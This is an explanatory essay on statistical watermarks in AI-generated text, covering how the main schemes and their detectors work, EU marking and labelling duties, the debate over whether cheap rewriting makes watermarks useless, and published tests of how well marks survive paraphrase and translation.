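# Are AI-text watermarks a useful policy tool if rewriting removes them?

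## How a text watermark works and what a law can ask for

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of an AI language model. Readers cannot see it, but a detector with the secret key can test for it without access to the model. Computer scientists developed several of the main methods in 2022 and 2023, usually citing concerns about student essays, spam and propaganda. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply generative AI to mark what their systems produce, with a transition period for older systems. The AI company Anthropic cited this requirement when it announced a watermark for its Claude models in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

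The pattern is in the wording, so rewriting a marked text by hand, by translation or with another model weakens or destroys the pattern. Critics conclude that governments should not bother to require such marks. Defenders answer that people use much of the text they take from a model without rewriting it, and that knowing the provenance of some text (where it came from and what happened to it) is better than knowing nothing. Part of the dispute is about how much a watermark can show even in unaltered text, which is mostly a question of arithmetic.

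### From random numbers to a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and the software around the model picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The random draw hardly matters when one word is far more likely than the rest. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability is on "Berlin". In *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka simulated 10,000 draws with "Berlin" at 99.9%, and it came up 9,997 times. But after "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic, "overcast" and "grey" are about equally good, so a random number determines which one is used.

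With a watermark, the software computes that random number from a secret key and the last few tokens of the text. To anyone without the key, the choices look as random as before. Someone with the key can recompute the number at every position in a finished text and check whether the words fit those numbers better than they would by chance. The text contains no hidden characters, and the company does not have to retrain the model. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi can recognise its digits in the list of moves.

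The watermark uses the preceding tokens so that it doesn't always favour the same words. It may favour "overcast" after one phrase and "grey" after another. If the calculation uses too few preceding tokens, the preference for certain words becomes noticeable, but if it uses too many, changing a single word disrupts the calculation at too many later positions.

### Two early schemes

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised his scheme in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He outlined it that year in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. For each candidate token, the software uses the key and the surrounding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token.

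The law firm Cravath gives this example in *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023). A model has written "I went to the library before it" and gives "closed" a probability of 0.40 and "rained" 0.30. The key happens to produce r = 0.3 for "closed" and r = 0.9 for "rained". Then 0.3^(1/0.40) is about 0.05 and 0.9^(1/0.30) is about 0.70. The second number is higher, so the model writes "rained".

The odd-looking exponent is there to leave the model's probabilities alone. If r is random, the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p. The token's rivals have probabilities that add up to 1 − p, so they all fall below x with chance x^(1−p). The token therefore wins with probability

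∫₀¹ x^(1−p) · p·x^(p−1) dx = p.

Over many different contexts "closed" still comes up 40% of the time, and the quality of the writing does not suffer.

The detector has the text but not the prompt, so it cannot recover p, but it can recompute r for every token and add up ln(1/(1−r)). That term is 2.30 for "rained" and would have been 0.36 for "closed". The terms average 1 in text produced without the key and more in marked text, because the rule favours high values of r.

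Aaronson also proved a bound on how much text this takes. The number of tokens grows like log(1/α)/H², where α is the error rate the operator tolerates and H is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length, while halving the entropy quadruples it. In a prototype built by the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. Tor Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, has since devised a more efficient test for the same scheme, at least in theory.

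*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a blunter method. At each step, the software uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the model may use only green tokens, which can rule out a word that is plainly right, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The main version instead adds a bonus to the score of every green token. This tips the choice towards green when many words would do, but changes almost nothing when one word dominates. The bonus distorts the model's probabilities, and a bigger one makes the watermark clearer but lowers the quality of the text somewhat. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, uses a keyed tournament instead, and Lattimore classes it with Aaronson's scheme as one that avoids such distortion.

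### The score on 200 tokens

The green-list scheme is the easier one to do sums with. Its detector counts green tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and g is the number of green tokens the detector finds. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use γT green tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So z measures how many standard deviations g is above that average.

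In a passage of 200 tokens (about 150 words) with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance. If the detector finds 140, the excess is 40, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, and z is about 5.7. If the operator flags only texts with that score or higher, the false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged as watermarked) is about one in 130 million.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set a lower threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with about 128 green tokens. At that threshold, the expected rate is roughly one false alarm in 30,000. They had a small open model, OPT-1.3B, write some 500 passages of this length from news prompts. The marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of them. No run produced more than one false alarm.

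These rates assume that each token is an independent coin toss, but repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times collects thirty green tokens from one piece of evidence. Counting each repeated phrase only once corrects for this. The number of false positives also grows with the number of texts the operator checks. At z = 4, a service that screened ten million human-written texts would flag about 300 of them. That is a far lower false positive rate than most detection tools can offer. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, judged that even a 1% rate is probably too high for many uses in education and spam filtering.

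### Short and predictable text

The one-in-130-million figure applies to 200 tokens of prose in which the model had a fairly free choice of words. In a 50-token passage with the same 70% of tokens on the green list, the detector finds 35 green tokens, while 25 would be expected by chance. The z-score is then only 2.8, and about one unmarked text in 430 would score as high.

Predictable text also weakens the watermark signal. Suppose the passage still has 200 tokens, but the model had no real choice at half of them. Only about half of those 100 tokens will be green, so the green count drops from 140 to 120 and z is again 2.8.

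Plenty of ordinary text leaves little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, and Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't affect that word. Code carries less of the mark than prose because much of it has to be exact, although its comments can carry some. Srinivasan says a children's story is easy to watermark, a maths solution is harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence is impossible because there is only one correct way to write it. The passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed were mostly near-copies of memorised text or templates such as hockey results with dates and times. A rule requiring watermarks will therefore work much more reliably for a long AI-written essay than for a two-line product review, even if nobody tries to remove the mark.

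### What a detector's answer means

Lattimore's detection procedure has two possible outputs, "watermarked" and "unknown". There is no output for "human", and no watermark detector could honestly have one.

A positive result indicates that a particular company's model probably produced at least some of the wording, but it does not identify the author. Anthropic states that its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that it contains no information about the user. If someone writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every English word. Light proofreading may leave no detectable trace because Claude contributes only a few corrections.

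A negative result is only weak evidence that a text was not AI-generated. The text may come from another company's model, which has a different key or no watermark. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists other possible reasons: the passage is very short, someone has paraphrased it or mixed it into other writing, or it was generated before the company began marking that model's output. Some older Claude models may also not mark text reliably when a developer changes the random sampling settings.

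If a company published its watermark key, anyone could check any text for the mark. But as Aaronson pointed out on AXRP, a public key would also help people remove the mark or add it to text the model didn't write. Companies therefore have good reason to keep the key secret, so everyone else has to trust their test results. In 2023, Aaronson knew of no way to build a watermark that the public could check but only the company could insert.

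Outsiders cannot easily check for a watermark without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out whether Claude's text carries one. A published test, run in ten configurations on a model that Anthropic says it marks, never found a watermark. A redesigned test did find a shift in that model's word choices that was absent from two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, in a pattern that broke the study's rules, and an unmarked open model could produce a shift just as large. The verdict, under the study's plan, was "inconclusive". For now, a regulator who wants to know whether a company marks its text will need that company's detector.

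### Signed metadata and style detectors

Two other techniques are also often called watermarks in public debate. One is signed metadata. When Claude produces an image file of a supported type, it attaches a cryptographically signed note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use, so any compatible tool can read it without a secret key. The signature is more conclusive than a statistical score, but the note is separate from the image itself and is lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude’s new text watermark works, flags its limitations* points out that plain text has nowhere to store such a note. A word-processor file could carry one, but text copied from the file into an email would not.

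The other is the style detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero. These products look for habits of phrasing that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. They need no key, so they can be tried on text from any model, including models whose makers refuse to cooperate. Their false positive rate has to be measured on sample texts, because it cannot be calculated from first principles as it can with a z-score, and it may be quite different for kinds of writing that the samples left out. Early versions attributed parts of the Declaration of Independence and the Bible to a machine. Aaronson argued in 2023 that such tools will always be catching up, because language models are trained to produce what a person would write.

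A company could also store everything its models produce and search it on request. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but the searches could reveal what other customers had been writing.

### Marking and labelling

A law can require AI-generated text to be marked, labelled, or both. Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in AI output, and this duty falls on the AI company. Labelling means telling readers visibly that a text is AI-generated, and this duty usually falls on whoever publishes it. The EU's AI Act contains both duties. It calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it professionally the deployer. According to *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, providers must make their output detectable by machine, while deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain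 kinds of text.

In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), signatories should use at least two layers of marking where necessary, for example metadata and a watermark, and should offer a way to detect them. When someone copies and pastes text, usually only the watermark stays with it.

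Even if a provider does everything the marking duty requires, the text can reach readers with no watermark signal because someone rewrote it first. How much the duty achieves depends on how often that happens.

A publisher that used AI knows that it did, so it can label the text even if rewriting has removed the watermark. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude’s text* explains that the EU duty to label covers published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply where a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A watermark might help an investigator catch a publisher that left the label off, but drafts, account records and staff testimony could also show that it used AI.

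## Is a watermark worth having if removal is cheap?

Security engineers judge a safeguard against a threat model, which states whom the safeguard should stop, what those people can do and how much effort they will make. A cheap bicycle lock can stop an opportunist but not a thief with an angle grinder. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) objected that governments and AI companies were promoting text watermarks without a clear threat model.

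The fact sheet for the October 2023 US executive order on AI promised guidance on watermarking and said federal agencies would use the tools to help Americans recognise authentic messages from their government. The intended target seems to be a forger who impersonates an agency. A watermark would be little help against him, because a real agency may draft its notices with a chatbot and a forger can write without one.

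### The critics' argument

Most critics have a different group in mind, people who want to pass off AI text as human writing. They argue that these people will rewrite the text, because rewriting hides the AI's role and takes almost no effort or money. The detector would then find only text from people who weren't trying to hide their use of AI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, applied this reasoning to state propaganda, where it is hardest to rebut. Governments can develop their own language models, and one running a disinformation campaign has no reason to watermark the output. Other users can have a second AI that adds no watermark reword the first one's text, and the second can be less capable. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) considered even a tiny model on the user's own computer good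 enough.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) reviewed published tests and concluded that watermarks largely survive light edits, but that paraphrasing by a second model weakens them substantially. OpenAI cited easy removal among its reasons for withholding its own text watermark in 2024.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker who can judge the quality of a text and generate variations of it can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that this rules out a guarantee against one very capable kind of attacker, but does not show that every watermark in use is worthless against everybody else.

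Gleichauf and Geer point out that security engineers also want to know when a defence has failed. But a text that has lost its watermark looks just like a text that never had one, so nobody can count the failures.

Critics of watermarks can cite a proposed label for spam as a precedent. In 2003 Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) either to plan a rule requiring a tag such as "ADV:" in the subject line of unsolicited commercial email or to explain why it opposed one. The FTC advised against the tag in 2005. It expected honest marketers to comply and outlaw spammers to ignore the rule, so a filter that looked for the tag would block honest advertising and let fraud through. Several US states and foreign countries had already tried such labels without reducing spam.

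The comparison is weak in one respect, though. Spammers evaded the labelling rule by doing nothing, whereas AI companies add watermarks by default and users have to act to remove them. The precedent is a good guide to people who will take that step, but it is little help in estimating how many will.

### The case for partial provenance

The FTC commissioners voted 4–1 to submit the report. The dissenter, Jon Leibowitz, agreed that labels would have only a minor effect on fraudulent spam, but thought they could modestly help people who wanted to sort or delete mail from legitimate companies. Defenders of watermarks similarly argue that the mark can be useful even if determined evaders escape it.

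In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the internet-law scholar Lilian Edwards has doubts about labelling duties and cites the history of spam labels. But she expects watermarks to survive in most consumer and commercial use, because people who are neither technical nor criminal seldom bother with dubious removal apps. Aaronson makes a similar point about students in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), where he says that in his experience most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort", since otherwise they would do the work.

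These are predictions from experience. An observation by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz is closer to evidence. Anyone can already run a text through the style detector Pangram and keep changing it until it passes as human, but he found that almost nobody does, and people get caught. He gave no count, and he would not have noticed the people who succeeded. Peer review provides firmer evidence, since marks hidden in papers have helped conference organisers catch careless reviewers.

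A university needs more than suspicion to punish a student, and a watermark score gives it a separate piece of evidence with a false positive rate that the operator can calculate. A watermark may not add much to suspicion itself if Pangram already catches careless people. Goedecke made a fair point about this in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, arguing that the new mark won't catch anyone who now gets away with passing off AI text, because a suspicious reader could already have used Pangram.

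Removal can also make matters worse for the person who tries it. Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a removal tool as a smoking gun, and Mowshowitz regards it as clear evidence of guilt. A student who paid for a watermark remover cannot claim to have merely forgotten to mention a chatbot. Investigators would need payment records or browser histories, because the text itself would not show that a remover had been used.

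Removal is sometimes a good outcome. Mowshowitz considers the watermark a success if it makes people rewrite the whole text in their own words. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about homework. A teacher may decide that a student who reworked a text enough to destroy the mark has engaged with the material, and may choose a mark that is easier to destroy.

Other uses involve no one trying to remove the watermark. AI companies collect text from the web to train new models, and models that learn from too much machine-written text can get worse, a problem known as model collapse. Liu and colleagues propose that each company use its own watermark to filter its models' output out of its training data. The company can keep the detector private, and customers don't notice the watermark. Rewriting also matters less, because text that people have edited may be more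 suitable for training. But the filter finds only text from the company's own models unless competitors share their detectors.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that owners of confidential documents could trace leaks by having a model watermark the summaries or rewrites it produces. Even EFF accepts that watermarks may help people understand material that others share without meaning to deceive.

Filtering on websites and social media is further off. A platform could in principle hide or demote long posts that carry a mark, which would catch a lot of bulk AI text that its senders never rewrote. According to a UK parliamentary briefing that Edwards cites, no major platform had begun filtering by watermark when the briefing appeared in 2026. One obstacle, according to EFF, is that if AI companies keep their detectors secret, a platform has to send every post to each company for checking.

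### A model of who removes the mark

The two sides disagree about how costly removal is and how much people stand to lose by leaving the mark in. A simple model puts these together. A user removes the mark when

c < p · d · L.

Here c is the burden of rewriting, including the user's time, any loss of quality and the trouble of finding a method that works. p is the chance that somebody checks the text, d is the detection rate, and L is the user's loss if the detector finds the mark. Suppose, in the critics' favor, that rewriting always removes the mark completely.

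People who would lose nothing if a detector flagged their text have no reason to pay for rewriting, however cheap it is. Suppose a student faces a 5% chance of being checked by a detector that finds 80% of watermarked texts, and would pay $250 to avoid the consequences of being caught. The student's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × $250 = $10, so the student rewrites only if it costs less than $10. At the same odds, a propagandist with $25,000 at stake rewrites only if it costs less than $1,000.

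The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 AI texts, 700 come from people with nothing to hide, 250 from casual hiders like the student and 50 from determined evaders like the propagandist. If rewriting costs $15, only the determined evaders do it. That leaves 950 marked texts, and the detector would find 80% of them, or 760, if someone checked them all. If a reliable tool lowers the cost to $2, the casual hiders rewrite too, which leaves 700 marked texts, and the detector would find 560.

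What those totals are worth depends on which texts the policy is about.

| Purpose of the policy | Texts that matter | Found if rewriting costs $15 | Found if rewriting costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI text out of training data | All 1,000 | 760 | 560 |
| Catching undisclosed AI use in coursework | 100, of which 90 come from casual hiders and 10 from determined evaders | 72 | 0 |
| Catching organised disinformation | 100, of which 10 come from casual hiders and 90 from determined evaders | 8 | 0 |

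When rewriting costs $15, the same watermark lets the detector find 76% of the texts that matter for training data, 72% of those in coursework and 8% of the disinformation. The drop to zero at $2 is unrealistically abrupt, because casual hiders differ in how much they know and worry. If half of them rewrote their texts, the detector would still find 36% of the coursework texts.

In the model, the cost of rewriting also limits how far a watermark can deter people from using AI at all. Suppose AI help is worth b dollars to a student. Leaving the watermark in place costs the student p · d · L on average, and removing it costs c, so the student gives up on AI only if b is smaller than both. If rewriting costs $2, the watermark will not deter anyone who gains more than $2 from cheating, even if the university doubles its penalties.

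### What removal costs in practice

People want to remove the mark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that many removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. Nemecek and colleagues recorded that one tool on the code-sharing site GitHub collected more than ten thousand stars (the site's form of bookmark) within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

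Many of these tools stripped out metadata or hidden characters, which leaves a watermark in the choice of words intact. Guillaume Meyer, who developed one of them, admitted that the rewriting needed to remove such a watermark did not yet work in his tool. So "almost nothing" is a reasonable estimate of the cost for someone who understands how the watermark works, but too low for someone who downloads the first tool they find. That person may end up with the watermark still in the text and a record of having tried to remove it. The cost will probably fall as better tools appear, which would move casual hiders towards the $2 column.

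The chance of a check is also low now. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted on 20 November that most people had no way to test for Claude's mark. Under the model, while that lasts, few users will have a reason to rewrite and few will get caught. Anthropic has said it will offer a public detector, which will raise p but may also lower c, because users will be able to check whether their rewriting worked.

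An 80% detection rate is optimistic for short texts. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, allowing one false alarm in a hundred. Even without rewriting, the detector found only 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token passages. At a 40% detection rate, the example's figure of 760 texts would fall to 380.

For people who produce text in bulk, most of the cost of removing a watermark is setup. If setup costs $500 and a sender produces 100,000 messages, it adds half a cent to each. A watermark filter would therefore work best against bulk senders who are careless or badly organised. Many spammers may be, but professional ones can remove the mark for less money per message than any student can.

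### Switching to an unmarked model

A user can avoid rewriting by choosing a language model without a watermark. In the model above, c is then the cost of rewriting or switching, whichever is lower. Switching may mean accepting weaker answers, paying for another subscription or learning to run a model at home.

When a company marks its output, the public gets most of the benefit, while the company risks losing customers who dislike the mark. Liu and colleagues see this as the main reason companies were slow to adopt text watermarks, and Aaronson told Axios that it made every company wary of going first.

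One argument for requiring watermarks by law is that a company loses fewer customers if its competitors have to mark their text too. Liu and colleagues describe this view, which likens watermarks to seat belts or food allergy labels. They do not oppose regulation, but they doubt that it is enough by itself, because open models are widely available and some countries will not regulate. They also warn that a universal mandate gives people who develop removal tools a single target. They prefer watermarks in settings where the people involved want them, such as a university that checks coursework.

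The commercial alternatives have since narrowed. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed the EU's Code of Practice by 2 August 2026, so a casual user who leaves Claude because of the watermark will soon have trouble finding a well-known chatbot without one. The duty to watermark hardly affects determined evaders, because they can still download and run open-weight models. Gleichauf and Geer describe open-source models as existing in no jurisdiction.

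Protecting the watermark can also hinder research. Anyone with a model's weights, or its full probabilities for each token, can choose words without using the company's key and so produce unmarked text. A company that wants all its model's text to carry the mark has to restrict that access, which some safety researchers need.

### When people misread a missing mark

A watermark that works on some texts may make people trust the rest too much. How misplaced that trust is again depends on who is writing. Suppose an editor receives the 1,000 AI texts from the example along with 1,000 human ones, can test for every company's mark and gets no false alarms. If rewriting costs $15, the detector flags 760 texts and leaves 1,240, of which 240 are AI-generated. A missing mark is therefore some evidence that a person wrote the text, since it lowers the chance that the text came from an AI from 50% to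 19%.

Now suppose the editor receives 100 honest human posts and the 100 disinformation posts. The detector flags 8 of the disinformation posts, so 92 of the remaining 192 posts, or 48%, are disinformation. A missing mark is therefore almost no evidence that a post is honest, and an editor who relies on it will trust the people who removed the mark.

Experiments with visible labels suggest that people make this kind of mistake. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 respondents judged political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a small effect of the same kind with Instagram-style posts in Germany, about a fifth as large as the effect of the label itself.

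Both studies concern visible labels on images, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden watermarks in text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that labels on text also increase trust in inaccurate unlabelled content, because readers assume that a person wrote it. With a watermark, the people most likely to make this mistake are those who use the detector, such as teachers, editors and judges.

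Some people will exploit a negative watermark result. Mowshowitz, who otherwise favours the watermark, worries that a cheat who has removed it will use the negative result as a defence. In Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, a philosopher fears that if people come to treat the detector as the authoritative test, technically skilled AI users will escape suspicion more easily than they do now. Edwards expects lawyers to argue that a missing watermark does or does not matter, depending on what suits their client. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) warns of the opposite deception, in which someone could forge a mark to discredit an authentic text.

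Better wording of the results would help a little. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on how often they wrongly attribute a text to a company and how often they wrongly rule that company out. But a busy teacher may still read "not supported" as "the student wrote it".

### Signatures as an alternative

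Many readers care less about which tool produced a text than about whether the person named on it stands behind it. A digital signature can show that. The author's software computes a digest, a short code that depends on every character of the text, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the author's key signed exactly this text. Gleichauf and Geer regard this as a solved problem, as long as the signature can be visible and readers have a trustworthy way to find out whose key it is.

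Signatures also create better incentives, because an author who wants readers to trust a statement has good reason to keep the signature attached. EFF makes this argument about cameras that sign their photographs, an approach it considers more workable than marking AI images. The FTC similarly recommended in 2005 that the industry develop email authentication instead of labels for advertising.

A signature would deal with the forger in the 2023 executive order much better than a watermark would. A ministry could sign its notices, and readers could distrust any that lacked a valid signature, whether a person or a machine had written them. But a signature does not show how the author produced the text. A student can sign an essay that a chatbot wrote, and a propagandist can sign under an invented name.

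Signatures are also fragile. If an editor corrects one comma, the check fails. Like other signed metadata, a signature is easily lost when someone copies the text. Most writing will remain unsigned for a long time, so a missing signature will prove as little as a missing watermark. If signatures replace watermarks, schools will still need another way to deal with AI-written coursework.

### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

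Much of this dispute is about facts researchers could measure, such as how many users rewrite the text, what a working removal tool costs, how often anyone checks for a watermark, and how well an unmarked model can replace a marked one. Outsiders can already test how well the published watermarking method survives rewriting, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot run the same test on Claude without Anthropic's detector.

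A university that receives hundreds of unedited chatbot essays needs to catch the careless students, even if the careful ones escape. The critics' conclusion that a watermark catches only people who "did not need catching" is therefore a judgement about what the policy is for. Someone may still think it unfair to punish students mainly for being bad at hiding what they did. Better measurements will not settle whether that is unfair, or whether a student who has rewritten every sentence by hand has evaded the rule or complied with it.

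Gleichauf and Geer thought that an uncertain verdict might be acceptable in education but not in most national security work, where more is at stake. They also urged governments to avoid choices that would be hard to reverse. The EU's Code of Practice, in the passage Edwards quotes, lets the companies that sign it choose which malicious behaviour to consider, based on plausible real-world threats, the type of content and how people will share it.

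## Rewriting tests and Google's watermark in Gemini

In the model above, rewriting always removes a watermark completely, an assumption that favours the critics. In practice, whether the watermark survives depends on how much of the original wording is left and how long the text is. Swapping a few adjectives leaves most of the signal in place, but retelling the text from memory removes almost all of it.

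### How edits weaken the signal

If the watermark uses h preceding tokens, changing one token spoils the score at its own position and at the next h positions.

Delbianco and colleagues work out the loss for a simple kind of editing. An editor who does not know the key replaces each token independently with probability δ, and the text keeps its length. A position still carries the signal only if the editor has left all h + 1 tokens alone, so the share that survives is on average

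(1 − δ)^(h+1).

The 200-token passage from earlier had 140 green tokens, 40 more than expected by chance, which gave a z-score of 5.7. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of its tokens. If h = 1, then 0.75², or 56%, of that excess survives, so the detector finds about 122 green tokens and z falls to 3.2. If h = 4, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, survives and z falls to 1.3, a score that about one in 11 unmarked texts would match or exceed.

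A longer text makes up for some of this. Four times as many tokens give four times the excess, but the standard deviation of the green count only doubles, so z doubles as well. At 800 tokens with h = 4, the edited text reaches about 2.7. The length a detector needs grows with the square of the loss, so when 24% of the signal is left, it needs about 18 times as much text as before. These are the figures when an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens:

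| Preceding tokens used (h) | Signal left | z at 200 tokens | z at 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 4.2 | 8.5 | about 180 |
| 1 | 56% | 3.2 | 6.4 | about 320 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.3 | 2.7 | about 1,780 |

The top row describes a watermark that uses one fixed green list at every position. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) mentions a scheme of this type, Unigram, whose designers wanted it to resist edits as much as possible.

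*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024) tested a compromise between resistance to edits and secrecy. The software took the random number from only one token in a window of four, whichever had the lowest keyed value, so an edit to the others often did no harm. This version held up better under rewriting than one that combined all four tokens, but it made the text somewhat more repetitive.

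The formula also assumes scattered edits, which do far more damage than the same number of edits in one place. With h = 4, if the editor replaces 50 tokens in a row, the detector loses those 50 positions and the next four. The detector then keeps 73% of the signal instead of 24%, and z is about 4.1. The watermark may therefore stay clear after a colleague rewrites one paragraph of a report but become undetectable after a program changes a word in every phrase.

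If someone replaces every token, δ is 1 and the formula gives zero. A longer text doesn't help then, because length only multiplies the remaining signal. But few people or programs replace every token. Rewrites tend to leave names, technical terms and stock phrases unchanged, and each sequence of more than h unchanged tokens still carries some signal.

### Tests of human and machine rewriting

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small Llama model write watermarked text, then had GPT-3.5 and a purpose-built rewriting model reword it. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

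Before rewriting, the AUC was above 0.999. Rewriting passages of about 200 tokens lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15. Rewriting 600-token passages lowered it by less than 0.1, even though GPT-3.5 shortened them to about 300 tokens on average.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students with writing experience to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length, offering a $100 gift certificate to each of the three best. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but the detector could still recognise their versions after about 800 tokens (some 600 words) on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The researchers concluded that rewriting mostly raises the amount of text a detector needs. A term paper is long enough, but most emails and reviews are too short.

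Later tests used stricter conditions. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) examined Aaronson's scheme on 400-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The usual detector found 87.8% of the unedited texts. It found 64.7% when random synonyms replaced 5% of the tokens, and 30.2% when the replaced tokens were the ones with the strongest signal. The model ran at a setting that made its word choices fairly predictable, so many of the texts were probably not far above the threshold before editing.

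Part of that loss comes from the detector, which adds up the scores of all tokens, so the edited tokens obscure the watermark in the rest. Li and colleagues designed a test that compares the full distribution of scores with the one unmarked text would produce. It can detect a minority of marked tokens that a sum would miss, and it found more of the edited texts.

*Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) compared four watermarks on text from a small open model. The watermarks' AUCs were between 0.95 and 0.99 on unedited text, between 0.64 and 0.87 after another model reworded it, and between 0.52 and 0.67 after translation into another language and back. The green-list scheme had the lowest score after translation, 0.52, which is close to guessing. One of the four takes the meaning of the preceding text into account to resist rewording, but it had the lowest score on reworded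 text.

In October 2026, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas reported tests of a green-list watermark that gives up some text quality for robustness (*Constitution-Guided Watermarking*). They had an AI agent tune the settings for requests prone to misuse, and allowed one false alarm in a thousand. Across all the kinds of request they watermarked, the detector found 97.5% of unedited answers. After rewriting, it found 17.0% of the misuse-prone answers with one rewriting model and 13.8% with another that had been optimised against the watermark, short of their 50% target. With the better of two standard settings, the detector found about 3%.

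These figures look much worse than those from 2023, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the difference. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 finds only about 5% of marked texts at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, and one with an AUC of 0.95 finds about 22%. The rates that Aremu and colleagues measured fall between these two. Better rewriting tools do not explain the difference, since the first of the two rewriting models was the purpose-built one from the earlier tests.

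So the 2023 and 2026 results are roughly consistent, and a detector can have a respectable-sounding AUC while missing most rewritten texts. A researcher estimating how much AI text is on the web can work with a weak signal, because small differences add up over many documents, but a university judging one essay needs a strict threshold, and at that threshold, rewriting by a model removes most of the detector's value. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, if all 300 people with something to hide rewrote theirs, a detector that still caught 15% of the rewritten texts would find 45.

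### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Rewriting changes words but is supposed to keep the meaning, so some researchers put the watermark in the meaning. SemStamp, a 2024 scheme, represents each sentence as a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The key and the preceding sentence determine which regions are green, and the model favours sentences in green regions. Rewording a sentence moves its point only a little, so the point often stays in the same region.

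*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that SemStamp still does badly against a model that rewrites freely. At a false positive rate of 5%, its detection rate fell from 91% to 22% after rewriting by GPT-3.5. Much as with tokens, the rewriting changes what comes before. GPT-3.5 often splits one sentence into two or merges two into one, so the next sentence has a different one before it and the detector checks the wrong regions. Deleting a fifth of the sentences at random lowered the detection rate to about 50%.

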